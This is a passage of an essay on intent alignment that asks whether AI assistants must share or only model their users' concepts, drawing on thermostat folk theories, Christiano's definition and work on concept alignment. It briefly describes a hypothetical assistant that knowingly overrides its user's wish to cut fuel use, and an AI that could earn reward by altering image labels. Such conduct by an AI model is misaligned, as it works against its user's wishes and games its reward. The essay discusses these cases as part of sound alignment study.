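# Must an AI assistant share its users' concepts, or only model them? Lay and expert concepts in intent alignment

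## Two requirements: sharing a user's concepts or modeling them

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. This definition is difficult to apply because people phrase their requests in terms of how they think the world works, and on many subjects specialists know that it works differently. An assistant with specialist knowledge will therefore receive requests that rest on false beliefs, and it still has to help the people who make them.

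One view is that intent alignment requires an assistant to think in the same concepts as its user, since otherwise it will misread the user's requests. The other is that the assistant can use specialists' better concepts as long as it also has an accurate model of the user's. Some hope that ordinary training on human data will produce aligned AI "by default", and the two views differ on what that training would have to achieve.

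### A request to a thermostat

Home heating supplies a case small enough to follow in full. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, described two beliefs about the thermostat that he found among ordinary Americans. On the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep the room near the setting. The furnace runs at one constant rate, so a higher setting makes it run for longer but not heat any faster. On the valve theory, the dial works like a gas burner or a water tap: the higher the setting, the more heat flows. Engineers side with the feedback theory. (Some newer heat pumps do vary their output. The furnace in the example that follows does not.)

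Suppose a user who would be comfortable at 21 degrees Celsius walks into a room at 15 and tells the AI assistant that controls the heating to "set it to 30". An engineer would understand this as a request to heat the room to 30 degrees, while someone with the valve theory would understand it as a request for a lot of heat right away.

Kempton interviewed 30 Michigan households about energy in general, then held 8 detailed interviews with 12 people about warmth and thermostats. He also used records from Princeton University researchers, who had logged thermostat settings every hour for two years in 26 identical townhouses in New Jersey. He picked out two of these houses. In one, the residents changed the setting at around 8 in the morning, at noon and in the early evening, as people would if they wanted a particular temperature for each part of the day. In the other, somebody changed it at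 least hourly whenever anyone was awake, and the settings ranged from 16 to 29 degrees over the two years. Kempton interpreted the second pattern as people using the valve theory. But he had no interviews from the New Jersey houses, and he acknowledged that a household quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern.

The interviews are better evidence, especially those with a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton calls Bill. Bill compared the thermostat to a gas pedal. When he was cold, he might turn it up high to get "a lot of air out fast" and turn it down after a while, though he sometimes held back because of a feeling he described as Calvinist. To explain why his parents' furnace turned on and off by itself at night, he worked out part of the feedback theory on the spot. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten it and probably gone back to using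 the thermostat as before.

Of the 12 people in the detailed interviews, two gave Bill's theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 houses with new thermostats, 62 percent of the residents said that a cold house would reach the desired warmth sooner with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24 and 46 percent would set the dial above the temperature they wanted in order to heat a cold house quickly, depending on what the researchers had asked them just before. Kempton estimated from these studies that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, and he suspected that most people held some mixture of the two theories. The estimate is rough, forty years old and relies on small samples. Answering "yes" to a single question about speed is also weaker evidence that someone holds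 the theory than an account as complete as Bill's.

The valve theory is wrong about how the furnace works, but it serves people who hold it fairly well. They turn the heat up in colder weather, which is right in many houses because draughts and uneven ducts leave some rooms cold. They also correctly expect higher settings to burn more fuel. Even setting the thermostat too high for a while in a cold room is more comfortable for someone who has just come in from outside, because cold clothes and cold walls keep them from feeling warm when the air first reaches 21 degrees. Someone with only the feedback theory would expect none of this. One informant's husband, reasoning from that theory, insisted that turning the heat down at night saves no fuel.

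### Lay concepts, expert concepts and conceptions

A lay concept is the way a non-specialist groups and explains things, and it may be coarse or mistaken. An expert concept is a specialist's way of doing the same, and it usually gives better predictions. This distinction follows Kempton's, between folk theories, which people pick up from everyday experience and from one another, and institutionalized theories, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments. For the thermostat, the expert concept includes the feedback theory as well as how a house loses heat and why cold walls chill the people between them. With those additions, the engineer can explain everything that the valve theorist gets right.

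A conception is a person's set of beliefs about what falls under a concept and why. In *On the explanatory value of the concept-conception distinction*, Lalumera (2013) argues that many conceptions can go with one concept, and that a conception can be wrong and get corrected while the concept stays the same. Her first example, from the political philosopher John Rawls, is that people who disagree about which principles are just still share the concept of justice, because each set of principles has the same role of assigning rights and duties. Another is the philosopher Tyler Burge's imaginary man who has come to believe that sofas are works of art or religious objects. He can disagree with everyone else about sofas only because he shares their concept, since otherwise he and they would be talking about different things.

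The valve theorist could be in the same position as the man with the sofas. Kempton imagines the theorist changing their mind with something like "Oh, I see, it's not a valve, it's an automatic switch", where "it" refers to the same box on the wall that they had thought was a valve. On this reading, the user and the engineer share the concept of a thermostat, and the user has a mistaken conception of it. This is a natural reading for a device that anyone can point to, but it needs more argument for things that nobody can point to.

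### The requirements stated

The sharing requirement is the claim that an assistant must think in its user's concepts to serve the user's intent. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) come close to this claim in *Concept Alignment*, writing that AI systems should understand the world through the same concepts humans use, and that this must come before any attempt to align values. The modeling requirement is the claim that an assistant need only represent its user's concepts accurately while thinking in better ones.

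Some of the same researchers had already built something that fits the modeling requirement. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross a road. An observer who assumes the person knows about the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. The paper's remedy is an observer that knows how the street really works and infers both the person's goal and the person's construal together. The construal is the simplified version of the street that the person is planning with. The observer never adopts it, and keeps the bike lane in its own model of the street.

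The two requirements differ in which theory the assistant uses to predict the furnace's behavior. If the user is a valve theorist, an assistant that shares the user's concepts predicts more heat per minute with the thermostat at 30 than at 21. An assistant that only models those concepts predicts that the user will expect this, but doesn't expect it itself.

Three hypothetical assistants receive the request. The first has only the valve theory. It immediately understands what the user wants, because it would have phrased the request the same way. It turns the dial to 30 and, once the user is warm, turns it down again. This does no harm, but the air reaches 21 degrees no sooner than it would have at the lower setting, and the assistant cannot tell the user this. If the user asks how to have the house warm by six o'clock, the assistant will suggest a higher setting when the right advice is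 to start heating earlier.

The second assistant has the engineer's theory and doesn't know that anyone thinks otherwise. It too turns the dial to 30, because it believes the user wants the room at 30 degrees, and it keeps the furnace running after the room reaches 21. Better engineering makes this worse, because the assistant then holds the room more steadily at a temperature nobody wanted.

The third has the engineer's theory and a user model, a representation of what this particular user believes, knows and wants. It allows that the user may think a higher setting heats faster, and may be saying "30" to ask for speed. It can set the dial to 21, or a few degrees higher until the walls have warmed, and explain why. It can also ask what the user wants. It should probably not be too sure of its reading, since even by Kempton's highest estimate half the population does not hold the valve theory,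 and somebody who asks for 30 may be drying laundry. Other things the user says or does will help show which reading is likelier.

In this case, modeling the user's concepts looks sufficient, and sharing them looks like a handicap. But this case is easy to model. Kempton points out that people who hold the feedback theory of thermostats also hold a valve theory, which they apply to taps and stoves. To model Bill, the engineer only has to imagine applying the valve theory to the wrong device, a thermostat. Some lay concepts may have no such counterpart in the expert's thinking, and then it is less clear what the assistant would use to build its user model.

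### Trying to do what the user wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defines an AI as intent-aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. That assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that H would mind it. None of these failures makes the assistant less aligned, because "aligned" describes their motives, not their knowledge or ability.

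In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "the assistant is trying to do what H wants". Read de re, the sentence is about the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, and it is false because the assistant is not trying to buy oranges. Read de dicto, it is about doing what H wants, whatever that turns out to be, and it is true. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so the assistant is aligned.

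By that standard, all three thermostat assistants can be intent-aligned, including the one that makes its user far too hot. So neither requirement follows from the definition alone; both are claims about what an assistant needs in order to succeed at what it is trying to do. Christiano does remark that if an assistant cannot recognize or communicate with H, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. A defender of sharing could use this to make a stronger claim, that an assistant with sufficiently alien concepts is in that position because nothing in its thinking amounts to "what H wants". This would not apply to the engineer's assistant, which understands that a person can want a temperature but has picked the wrong one.

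The phrase "what H wants" is unclear even among people who share their concepts. Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise and this phrase more problematic than "trying". Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* makes a similar complaint about technical proposals for alignment, which often leave the meaning of "human preferences" at an intuitive level. In the cold room, the user wants at least three things. They want the dial at 30, they want the room to warm faster than it would at 21 (which this furnace cannot do), and they want to be comfortable soon. An assistant that is trying, de dicto, to do what the user wants still has to choose among these, and the de dicto reading doesn't help it choose.

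Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, raised this issue in the comments under Christiano's post. Suppose that H is wrong about their own true values and so wants the AI to do something harmful. An AI that did it would be aligned by Christiano's definition, but not by a broader one under which aligned systems reliably pursue beneficial goals. Christiano replied that by "wants" he meant an idealization, which he admitted was hard to define, and that to him "truly wants" only added emphasis. Dai answered that in everyday English "wants" usually refers to what people currently understand themselves to want, and that readers would keep getting confused.

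Two of Christiano's other remarks in that exchange fit the thermostat case better than Dai's example does, because the thermostat user is wrong about a furnace, not about values. Christiano wrote that he has preferences over what his robot does but could still give the wrong answer if asked which action he wanted, because those preferences can depend on facts he does not know. He also wrote that people normally say a helper made a mistake if it fails to notice or mention something that would totally change a person's view of what they wanted. The furnace's single speed is such a fact. If "wants" is read narrowly, the assistant should set the dial to 30, but with even mild idealization, it should get the user warm soon.

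A difficulty with mild idealization is that an assistant that serves what its user would want after learning how furnaces work may be serving preferences the actual user never comes to have. In Kempton's interviews, Bill reached part of the feedback theory and then lost it. Three people told Kempton that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a husband or wife out of turning up the thermostat to heat the house faster.

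### Misunderstanding a request and not trying to fulfil it

An assistant can serve the user in the cold room badly for two unrelated reasons. The engineer's assistant is trying to do what the user wants but is wrong about what that is. A different assistant might understand that the user wants to be warm soon, yet hold the room at 17 degrees because its developer trained it to keep fuel bills low. In Christiano's terms, only this second assistant is misaligned. More knowledge about the user would make the engineer's assistant better at its job but no more aligned, and it would not improve the second assistant.

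A single bad evening may not show which failure has occurred, but a correction from the user often will. If the user tells the engineer's assistant that the number was meant to make the furnace heat faster, it turns the dial down. The same remark doesn't change what the fuel-saving assistant does, because it already knew what the user wanted.

The boundary can still be unclear. In the same comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, asked about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a machine infers from a person's behavior what reward the person is pursuing. A machine that starts from poor assumptions about how people behave could infer an entirely wrong reward. Kosoy asked how to distinguish being wrong about what the user wants from optimizing something unrelated. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, who had defended Christiano's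 way of dividing up the problem, said that the system Kosoy described would not be intent-aligned, though he granted that the case was fuzzy. He found it clearer that the system was not corrigible (open to correction). His answer suggests that, in the thermostat example, the misunderstanding becomes the assistant's own goal if the assistant settles on 30 degrees once and then pursues it whatever the user says next.

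Sharing a user's concepts and modeling them both help an assistant understand the user, but neither gives it a motive to act in the user's interest. A swindler needs an accurate model of the victim's beliefs, and some swindlers share those beliefs and still cheat the victim.

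## The argument for sharing users' concepts

The thermostat request is easy to interpret once somebody knows about the valve theory. Most of what people want from an assistant is harder to interpret because they never spell it out. They approve of one result and complain about another, and the assistant has to work out what they would think of the next one. According to the argument for sharing, an assistant whose concepts differ from the user's will predict this incorrectly.

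### How a learner extends examples

People value things as instances of concepts. Kaj Sotala (2015), in *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, explains this in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which situations are worth reaching. On this account, a concept groups together situations that lead to similar rewards, and a value is a concept that has become rewarding for its own sake. A child praised for sharing toys eventually wants to share even without praise. The child now values generosity and will recognize it in situations where nobody ever praised it.

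A learner sees only some examples of what a person values, and has to extend them to new cases by treating some things as alike. The examples alone don't determine which things to treat as alike. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrated this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI gets its reward for pictures labeled "happy". In its training pictures, the smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and the others have the word "sad". The AI could group these pictures by face or by text and earn the same reward either way. If it groups them by text, it can later earn reward by changing the text, once it gains the ability to do so.

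Rane and colleagues make a similar point about words, using an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and all three meanings fit everything the linguist can observe. Rane and colleagues conclude that using a word correctly is weak evidence of understanding it as other people do, and that people and machines need to share an underlying conceptual structure.

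So a learner with different concepts can agree with the user about every example and then disagree about a new case. People who share a concept can also disagree about new cases. Sotala gives the example of the airplane, whose invention raised the question of whether landowners also owned the air above their land. Everyone involved had the concept of owning land, but it had never been applied to flight, and people with different interests extended it differently.

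### Missing concepts and better concepts

Robotics researchers have met the same problem in practice. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that carries a mug of coffee. If the robot represents how efficiently it moves but not which way up the mug is, it cannot learn that the user cares about spills. The paper recommends that engineers explicitly align a robot's representations with people's as well as teaching it the task, since people will judge how well it performs. An earlier paper, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022), proposed aligning the representation first and teaching the task afterwards.

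Engineers can also build in the features they think people care about, but the survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that this helps only if they choose the right ones. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) therefore uses people's preferences to shape how a robot's vision system represents what it sees.

These robots lack something that their users have. Adding the mug's orientation to a robot's representation doesn't require removing anything, even knowledge of motors that its user lacks. Several of Rane and colleagues' warnings are also about machines with poor concepts. They mention an image classifier that had learned to recognize wolves by the snow behind them, and a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because, as they put it, it didn't understand that people cross roads away from crosswalks. A specialist would want to correct both machines,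 so these cases don't help decide whether an assistant with better concepts than its user should give them up.

In another example, Rane and colleagues suggest that an adult and a young child might find it hard to agree on a fair share of juice. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into both. But an adult who knows about this mistake can predict which glass the child will want, and can pour equal amounts, or amounts that will look equal to the child, without believing that the taller glass holds more. Sotala discusses the same finding but is less worried by it, because children rarely suffer a crisis when they learn about volume, since few of their values depended on confusing it with height.

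### Experiments on similarity

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a 16th-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both know the same materials well, but the alchemist would probably learn little from watching the chemist's experiments. To measure such differences, the paper describes an agent's representations by its answers to questions of the form "is *a* closer to *b* than to *c*?" Two agents are aligned to the extent that they give the same answers.

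They then treat teaching as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering such questions, and each answer has a probability ε of coming out reversed in the student's own representation. The most useful information that an answer can carry, in bits, is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

A student who agrees with the teacher on 90 percent of the questions needs at least 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned student. At 70 percent agreement, the student needs at least 8.4 times as many, and at 50 percent no number of answers is enough. Below 50 percent, learning gets easier again, because a student who knows that 90 percent of the answers are reversed can flip them all and do as well as one who agrees on 90 percent. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation between alignment and learning speed, with the slowest learning at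 intermediate alignment.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. They measured few-shot learning, which is learning a new category from a few examples (here 1 to 80). The five models most aligned with people did far better than the rest, and the five least aligned did better than five in the middle. The pattern was similar for photographs that fool most such models. By one measure of alignment, the most aligned group identified 60 percent of these correctly, the least aligned 31 percent and the middle group 10 percent. Alignment predicted about 20 percent of the variation in how well models learned from a single example. The effect was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged.

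Something other than the noisy line may have produced the U shape. In the theory, results are worst at 50 percent agreement, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured each model's distance from the average alignment of all 491 models, which could be at a different point. Model design may also explain some of the good results at low alignment, since every model in the BEiT family had very low alignment and strong few-shot learning.

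For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and had people rate them from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and loyalty. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were to one another. A simple learning program then had to learn the ratings by trial and error, using a table of similarities between the actions from one of 20 language models. On each of 1,000 turns, it chose one of ten actions and received a score close to people's rating of it. The researchers trained it on 25 of the actions and tested it on the other 25.

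The reason for expecting similarity to matter is visible in the formula for one such program's predictions:

ŷ = N K⁻¹ y

Here *y* is the list of ratings already seen, *K* holds the similarities among the rated actions, and *N* holds the similarities between those actions and the new ones. If people think stealing candy is much like stealing money, but the program's table gives the two a low similarity, then a bad score for stealing candy will hardly lower the program's prediction for stealing money. Wynn and colleagues showed, under simplifying assumptions, that an error in *N* does more damage than an equal error in *K*.

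The program generally did better on the unseen actions when a model's similarity judgments matched people's more closely. The rank correlation between this match and the average score was 0.63 for morality and 0.41 for honesty, but only 0.23 for how enjoyable an action would be. A closer match had no significant benefit for difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because an action that is hard for one person may be easy for another. They also tried a table that counted two actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length. While practicing on the morality ratings, the program chose immoral actions 594 times in 1,000 turns with this table, and 38 times with a table of people's own similarity judgments.

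These ratings all reduce a value to one number per action. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticizes a similar practice in inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that human values form a hierarchy and that a single scale loses the relations between them. If that is right, Wynn and colleagues tested a simplified version of the sharing argument, in which concepts affect how good an action seems but not how one value relates to another.

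### Does the learner have to think in the user's concepts?

These experiments support the view that a learner needs access to people's similarity judgments, but it may not need to use them for its own thinking. Wynn and colleagues fixed each program's similarity table in advance, so the program couldn't revise it, or keep one table for its own purposes and another for predicting what people would say. An assistant that met the modeling requirement would keep two such tables. The program whose table held people's own judgments already had a very simple user model.

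Sucholutsky and Griffiths's theory is also compatible with an assistant that only models its users' concepts. The theory treats the reversed answers as random, so the most a student can do is flip every answer. But lay concepts usually differ from expert ones in a regular way. Somebody who knows the valve theory can predict which of a user's expectations about heating will differ from an engineer's. A student who could tell which answers were reversed would lose no accuracy, however many there were. On this reading, success depends on how easily the learner can find a mapping between the two sets of concepts, and similarity is one thing that makes a mapping easy to find.

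The chat models that Wynn and colleagues tested, now several generations old, fit this reading. GPT-4's similarity ratings were the closest to people's of all 20 models, but correlated with them at only 0.40. When nine chat models played the game in text, most of them averaged less than one immoral action, and the correlation between similarity and score fell to 0.1. Wynn and colleagues think training on human preferences had already prepared the models for the task. If so, the models had learned what people condemn without learning to group actions quite as people do. But the game was too easy for them, and a harder one might show a larger effect.

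Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) suggests a test for shared concepts that has the same ambiguity between sharing a concept and only modeling it. The test is to train a translator between a person's brain activity and an AI's internal activity, then check whether the person's activity for "cat" leads to the AI's representation of a cat. Success would show that the translator can map one to the other. An engineer who could use any remark by a valve theorist to correctly predict what the theorist expects would pass a similar test without believing the valve theory.

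Sotala's answer to a harder case is also closer to modeling than to sharing. Suppose an AI has learned to stay inside a box, and then learns quantum physics, in which location may no longer be a fundamental property. Physicists who learn this don't start jumping out of windows, because they still care about their health and their friends, and everyday ideas of location serve those concerns better than quantum ones do. Sotala would like the AI to use its new physics but still judge whether it is in the box by its old idea of location.

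An assistant that replaces expert concepts with lay ones also takes on the errors in the lay concepts. Sucholutsky and Griffiths limit their conclusions to tasks that people set and can do well. For protein folding or drug design, they recommend aligning a model with the laws of the system rather than with people, and they warn that a model aligned with people may reproduce their social biases. Rane and colleagues accept that strange solutions can be desirable when the aim is discovery, and want humanlike concepts mainly for machines that work among people. Many lay requests require an assistant both to understand people and to reason beyond their concepts. A patient who describes a pain, for example, wants the doctor to understand the description and then think about it as a doctor.

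The remaining argument for sharing is more modest. An assistant needs evidence to learn how its user's concepts map onto its own, and it would need less if it already grouped things as the user does. This could matter a good deal when the user has given only two or three examples.

### Experts and novices in conversation

People often communicate successfully despite a gap in knowledge. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied pairs of people who had to arrange complex figures by talking about them. One partner offered a description, and the two repaired, expanded or replaced it until both accepted it. Referring to the same figure again then took less effort. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (1992), one pair needed 54 words and six turns to deal with a figure at first, but only four words and two turns by the sixth trial.

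Isaacs and Clark (1987), in *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices*, gave a similar task with pictures of New York City landmarks to people who knew the city (experts) and people who did not (novices). Partners worked out almost immediately how much the other knew, and experts chose between names and descriptions accordingly. Novices learned some of the names during the task.

The New Yorkers made themselves understood by changing how they talked, while keeping what they knew about the city. Under the modeling requirement, an assistant must do the same. Rane and colleagues draw on related research to argue that machines should align their concepts with people's through interaction, but the partners in these tasks mostly came to share a way of referring to particular pictures. The thermostat case is not closely comparable, though, because both partners had the pictures in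 front of them and could succeed without correcting anyone's theory of how something works.

Experts are worse at judging what other people know when they can't talk to them. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) asked people who had seen companies' actual earnings to predict what less informed people had forecast. Their predictions leaned toward the true figures, even though they could earn money by being accurate. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience how long a novice would need for a complex task. Those with more expertise predicted less accurately, tending to underestimate the time, and techniques intended to correct this did little. According to *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter of *How People Learn*, expertise affects what people notice and how they organize and represent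 it. This might explain the errors, because such differences would be harder to set aside than a list of extra facts.

This is better evidence for sharing than the juice or wolf cases, because here having the better concepts makes it harder to model the worse ones. But the evidence is about human minds, and an AI need not have the same weakness. Hinds's results also suggest that people with intermediate experience may judge novices best, so concepts close to the user's could help even where identical ones would not. Conversation may make up for some of the difficulty. If a New Yorker used an unfamiliar name, the listener would soon say so, and an assistant gets the same kind of correction when it asks its user what "30" is for.

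### Teaching people the machine's concepts

Another way to close the gap is to change the user's concepts. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Been Kim pictures human and machine concepts as two circles that only partly overlap. Kim compares the concepts outside the overlap to *jeong*, a Korean word for a non-romantic attachment between liking and loving that takes time to grow. To explain it properly to a foreigner, Kim would have to explain a lot about Korea. Kim thinks people should learn some of the concepts that only machines have, both to communicate with machines and to be ready for unexpected behavior.

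Lisa Schut, a former professional chess player, tried this with Kim and others on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. They searched its internal representations for patterns that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected. They then tested whether another program could learn these patterns from examples, which eliminated 96 percent of them. They also removed patterns that human games could explain better than AlphaZero's own games. Grandmasters then chose moves in one set of positions, saw what AlphaZero would have played there, and tried a new set. All of them improved, some significantly, although there were some concepts that none of them learned. In one game, AlphaZero gave up its queen for long-term control of the board, which human players rarely do without an immediate gain.

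The grandmasters saw only moves, without explanations, and had to make the connections themselves. Kim says their coaches may spend weeks, months or even years teaching them one new thing. A lay user has neither their background nor their reasons for making the effort. Chess also has winners and losers, so the researchers could check that AlphaZero's ideas were worth learning. When an assistant offers a new concept in medicine or finance, the user often won't be able to check whether it is worth learning.

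Coining a word is less demanding. Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarizes work on this, including *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 position paper with Robert Geirhos and Kim. The researchers add one new word to a language model, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and adjust the numbers that represent the word until using it produces answers like those in a set of examples. Then they ask the model what the word means. In one early trial, the examples were all very short answers, and the model gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking it for "a lack answer" on how to make tiramisu did produce a recipe of only a few words, although the synonym had looked like a mistake. The synonym also worked to some extent on a different model.

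Hewitt calls such words machine-only synonyms. They would mislead a lay user, who already knows what "lack" means and would never guess this use of it. A newly coined word avoids that confusion, but the user, who only wants a warm room, still has to learn it. Kempton's informant Bill once partly understood the thermostat, but seven months later he had forgotten what he knew. A word for a result may be easier to remember than a word for a mechanism. A user and an assistant could agree to use "early start" for having the house warm by six, much as partners in the conversation studies settled on short names for odd figures. The user would know what to expect from an early start and could still think of the thermostat as a valve.

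## Whether lay speakers mean their own concept or the experts'

Before an assistant can work out why a user wants something, it has to know which things the user's words apply to. Philosophers call these things a word's extension, so the extension of "rabbit" is all the rabbits. Lay people and specialists sometimes apply the same word to different things. If a user with a mistaken idea of arthritis asks about "arthritis", the question could be about the disease doctors know or the one the user imagines.

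### Elms and gold

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of both was the same, roughly that of a common tree that loses its leaves. He argued that his word "elm" still applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, just as a botanist's words do, and that nothing in his own head could explain the difference. He explained it by a "division of linguistic labor", in which some people know how to recognize elms and everyone else relies on them when using the word.

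Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and others can test whether a metal is gold. Most people who wear a gold wedding ring want it to be gold, not just look like it, but few of them could check. They need to know the word but don't need to know the test, because they can go to somebody who does. Putnam compared words like "gold" to a steamship, which several people have to operate together, and thought that philosophers had treated all words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone. He did not think that every word works like a steamship, since "chair" doesn't and "water" didn't until chemistry developed.

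Suppose a user who, like Putnam, cannot tell an elm from a beech asks an assistant to order an elm for the garden. If the assistant had only the user's concept of an elm, it would have no reason to order an elm rather than a beech. The user is relying on it to order the right tree, which it can do if it has a botanist's concept.

### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Tyler Burge, whose sofa example appeared earlier, extended this argument from words to thoughts. In his best-known example, a patient has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. He comes to believe that he also has it in his thigh. According to a review of Burge's essays, *Foundations of Mind*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The man gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

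Burge next imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments like the one in his thigh, so he may be right when he says he has it there. In a passage that the MIT Open Learning Library reproduces, Burge argues that this second man lacks some, and probably all, of the beliefs that we normally describe with the word "arthritis". His beliefs are about a broader ailment. Since only other people's usage has changed, Burge concludes that what a person believes depends partly on the community. This is a case of anti-individualism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* defines as the thesis that most mental states that represent something depend for their nature on more than the individual's own body and other characteristics.

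On Burge's account, the patient and the doctor share a concept of arthritis, and the patient has a false conception of it. (Putnam used "concept" for what a speaker has in mind, which is closer to a conception.) If Burge is right, an assistant that thinks about arthritis as doctors do already shares the patient's concept and understands what he is asking about, so it can meet the sharing requirement here without giving up any medical knowledge. It would still need a model of the patient's conception to make sense of why he mentions his thigh.

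### A concept of the patient's own

The opposing view is that the patient uses "arthritis" to express his own concept, which covers thighs as well as joints. His claim about his thigh may then be true, and his only mistake is about how other people use the word. One argument for this view is that the man would behave the same way in either community. He would feel the same ache, worry about it as much and make the same appointment. A user model meant only to predict what he will do gains nothing from the difference Burge describes.

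But this view has trouble explaining why the patient gives up a belief when the doctor corrects him. If he had said something true in his own terms, he would only need to choose another word. The view also implies that he and the doctor had different ailments in mind whenever they discussed his ankles, although they seemed to understand each other.

One compromise divides the patient's thought into two parts. The community determines one part, which settles what his word refers to, and the other part is his own and explains what he does. Another reply questions what kind of mistake he made. Burge treats it as an incomplete understanding of the word, but if the patient was simply misinformed about a disease, he could share the doctor's concept without depending on the community for it. McKinsey goes further in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, arguing that Burge's argument does not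 come close to showing what either side has claimed it shows.

An assistant doesn't have to settle this dispute to help the patient. Suppose he asks it for exercises for the arthritis in his thigh. It needs to know that doctors would not call this arthritis, that he does, and that his thigh hurts. With that knowledge, it won't send him exercises for stiff joints or simply tell him that the condition doesn't exist. On one view, it should tell him that he is wrong about what he has, and on the other, that doctors use the word more narrowly than he does.

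Burge's example depends largely on the patient's readiness to accept the doctor's correction. People may accept correction more readily for some words than for others.

### Experiments on "water", "cat" and "gold"

Putnam's most famous example is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes and seas are filled with a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. Putnam held that it is not water, because "water" applies only to the same liquid as the stuff we already call water, and it may take science to find out whether a liquid is the same. He thought this was true even in 1750, when nobody could have told the two apart. Essentialism is the view that a hidden nature of this kind determines what a word applies to.

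In *Water Is Not H2O*, which reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates in total, Malt (1994) asked participants to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain, including some that people call "water" and some that they don't. The estimates did not explain well which liquids people call "water". Participants thought that tea was 91 percent H2O and salt water 83 percent, though salt water is presumably water and tea is not. Other results suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also matter. Malt concluded that "water" may have a strict sense that fits essentialism and a more general sense, in common use, that covers mixtures with varying amounts of H2O.

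Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, tested how people would respond to a discovery. They gave 28 London students stories about cats, water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. In one story, scientists find that all cats are robots controlled from Mars, including the student's own pet, Tibby. In another, cats are mammals, but a vet finds that Tibby is a robot. The students then marked statements as true or false.

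If all cats turn out to be robots, essentialism implies that Tibby is still a cat and that people were wrong about what cats are. The students judged two statements, that Tibby was a cat and that she was not, along with similar pairs for the other kinds. They answered both as essentialism predicts in 58 percent of cases. In 31 percent they contradicted themselves by marking both as true or both as false. When only Tibby was a robot, essentialism implies that she was never a cat, but only 46 percent of the pairs of answers fitted this. In a second experiment, 37 students contradicted themselves less often (15 percent when the whole kind had changed and 20 percent when one individual had), although 27 of them said that nobody could consistently give contradictory answers.

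Braisby and colleagues interpret the contradictions as a sign that these words have more than one sense. In one sense "cat" means the animals we have been calling cats, whatever they are, and in another it means something feline. But the wording of the statements may have contributed to the contradictions. One statement was "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars", and a student who noticed mainly that the second half was true might have marked the whole as true.

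The experiments also tested essentialism more directly than deference. The students learned what the scientists had discovered, but not whether the scientists still called these things cats, so even a student willing to follow scientific usage might not know what it was. Braisby and colleagues said that deference to scientists still needed investigation, and suggested that it might vary with the subject and the type of expert.

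Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, let people say that a word has two senses. They recruited 600 people online and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some of them read about a Twin Earth liquid, metal or animal that looked just like water, gold or a tiger but had a different hidden nature. These participants could answer that it is water (or gold, or a tiger), that it is not, or that there is a sense in which it is, but that if you think about what it really means to be water (or gold, or a tiger), there is also a sense in which it is not.

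| Same appearance, different hidden nature | Two senses | Is one | Is not one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
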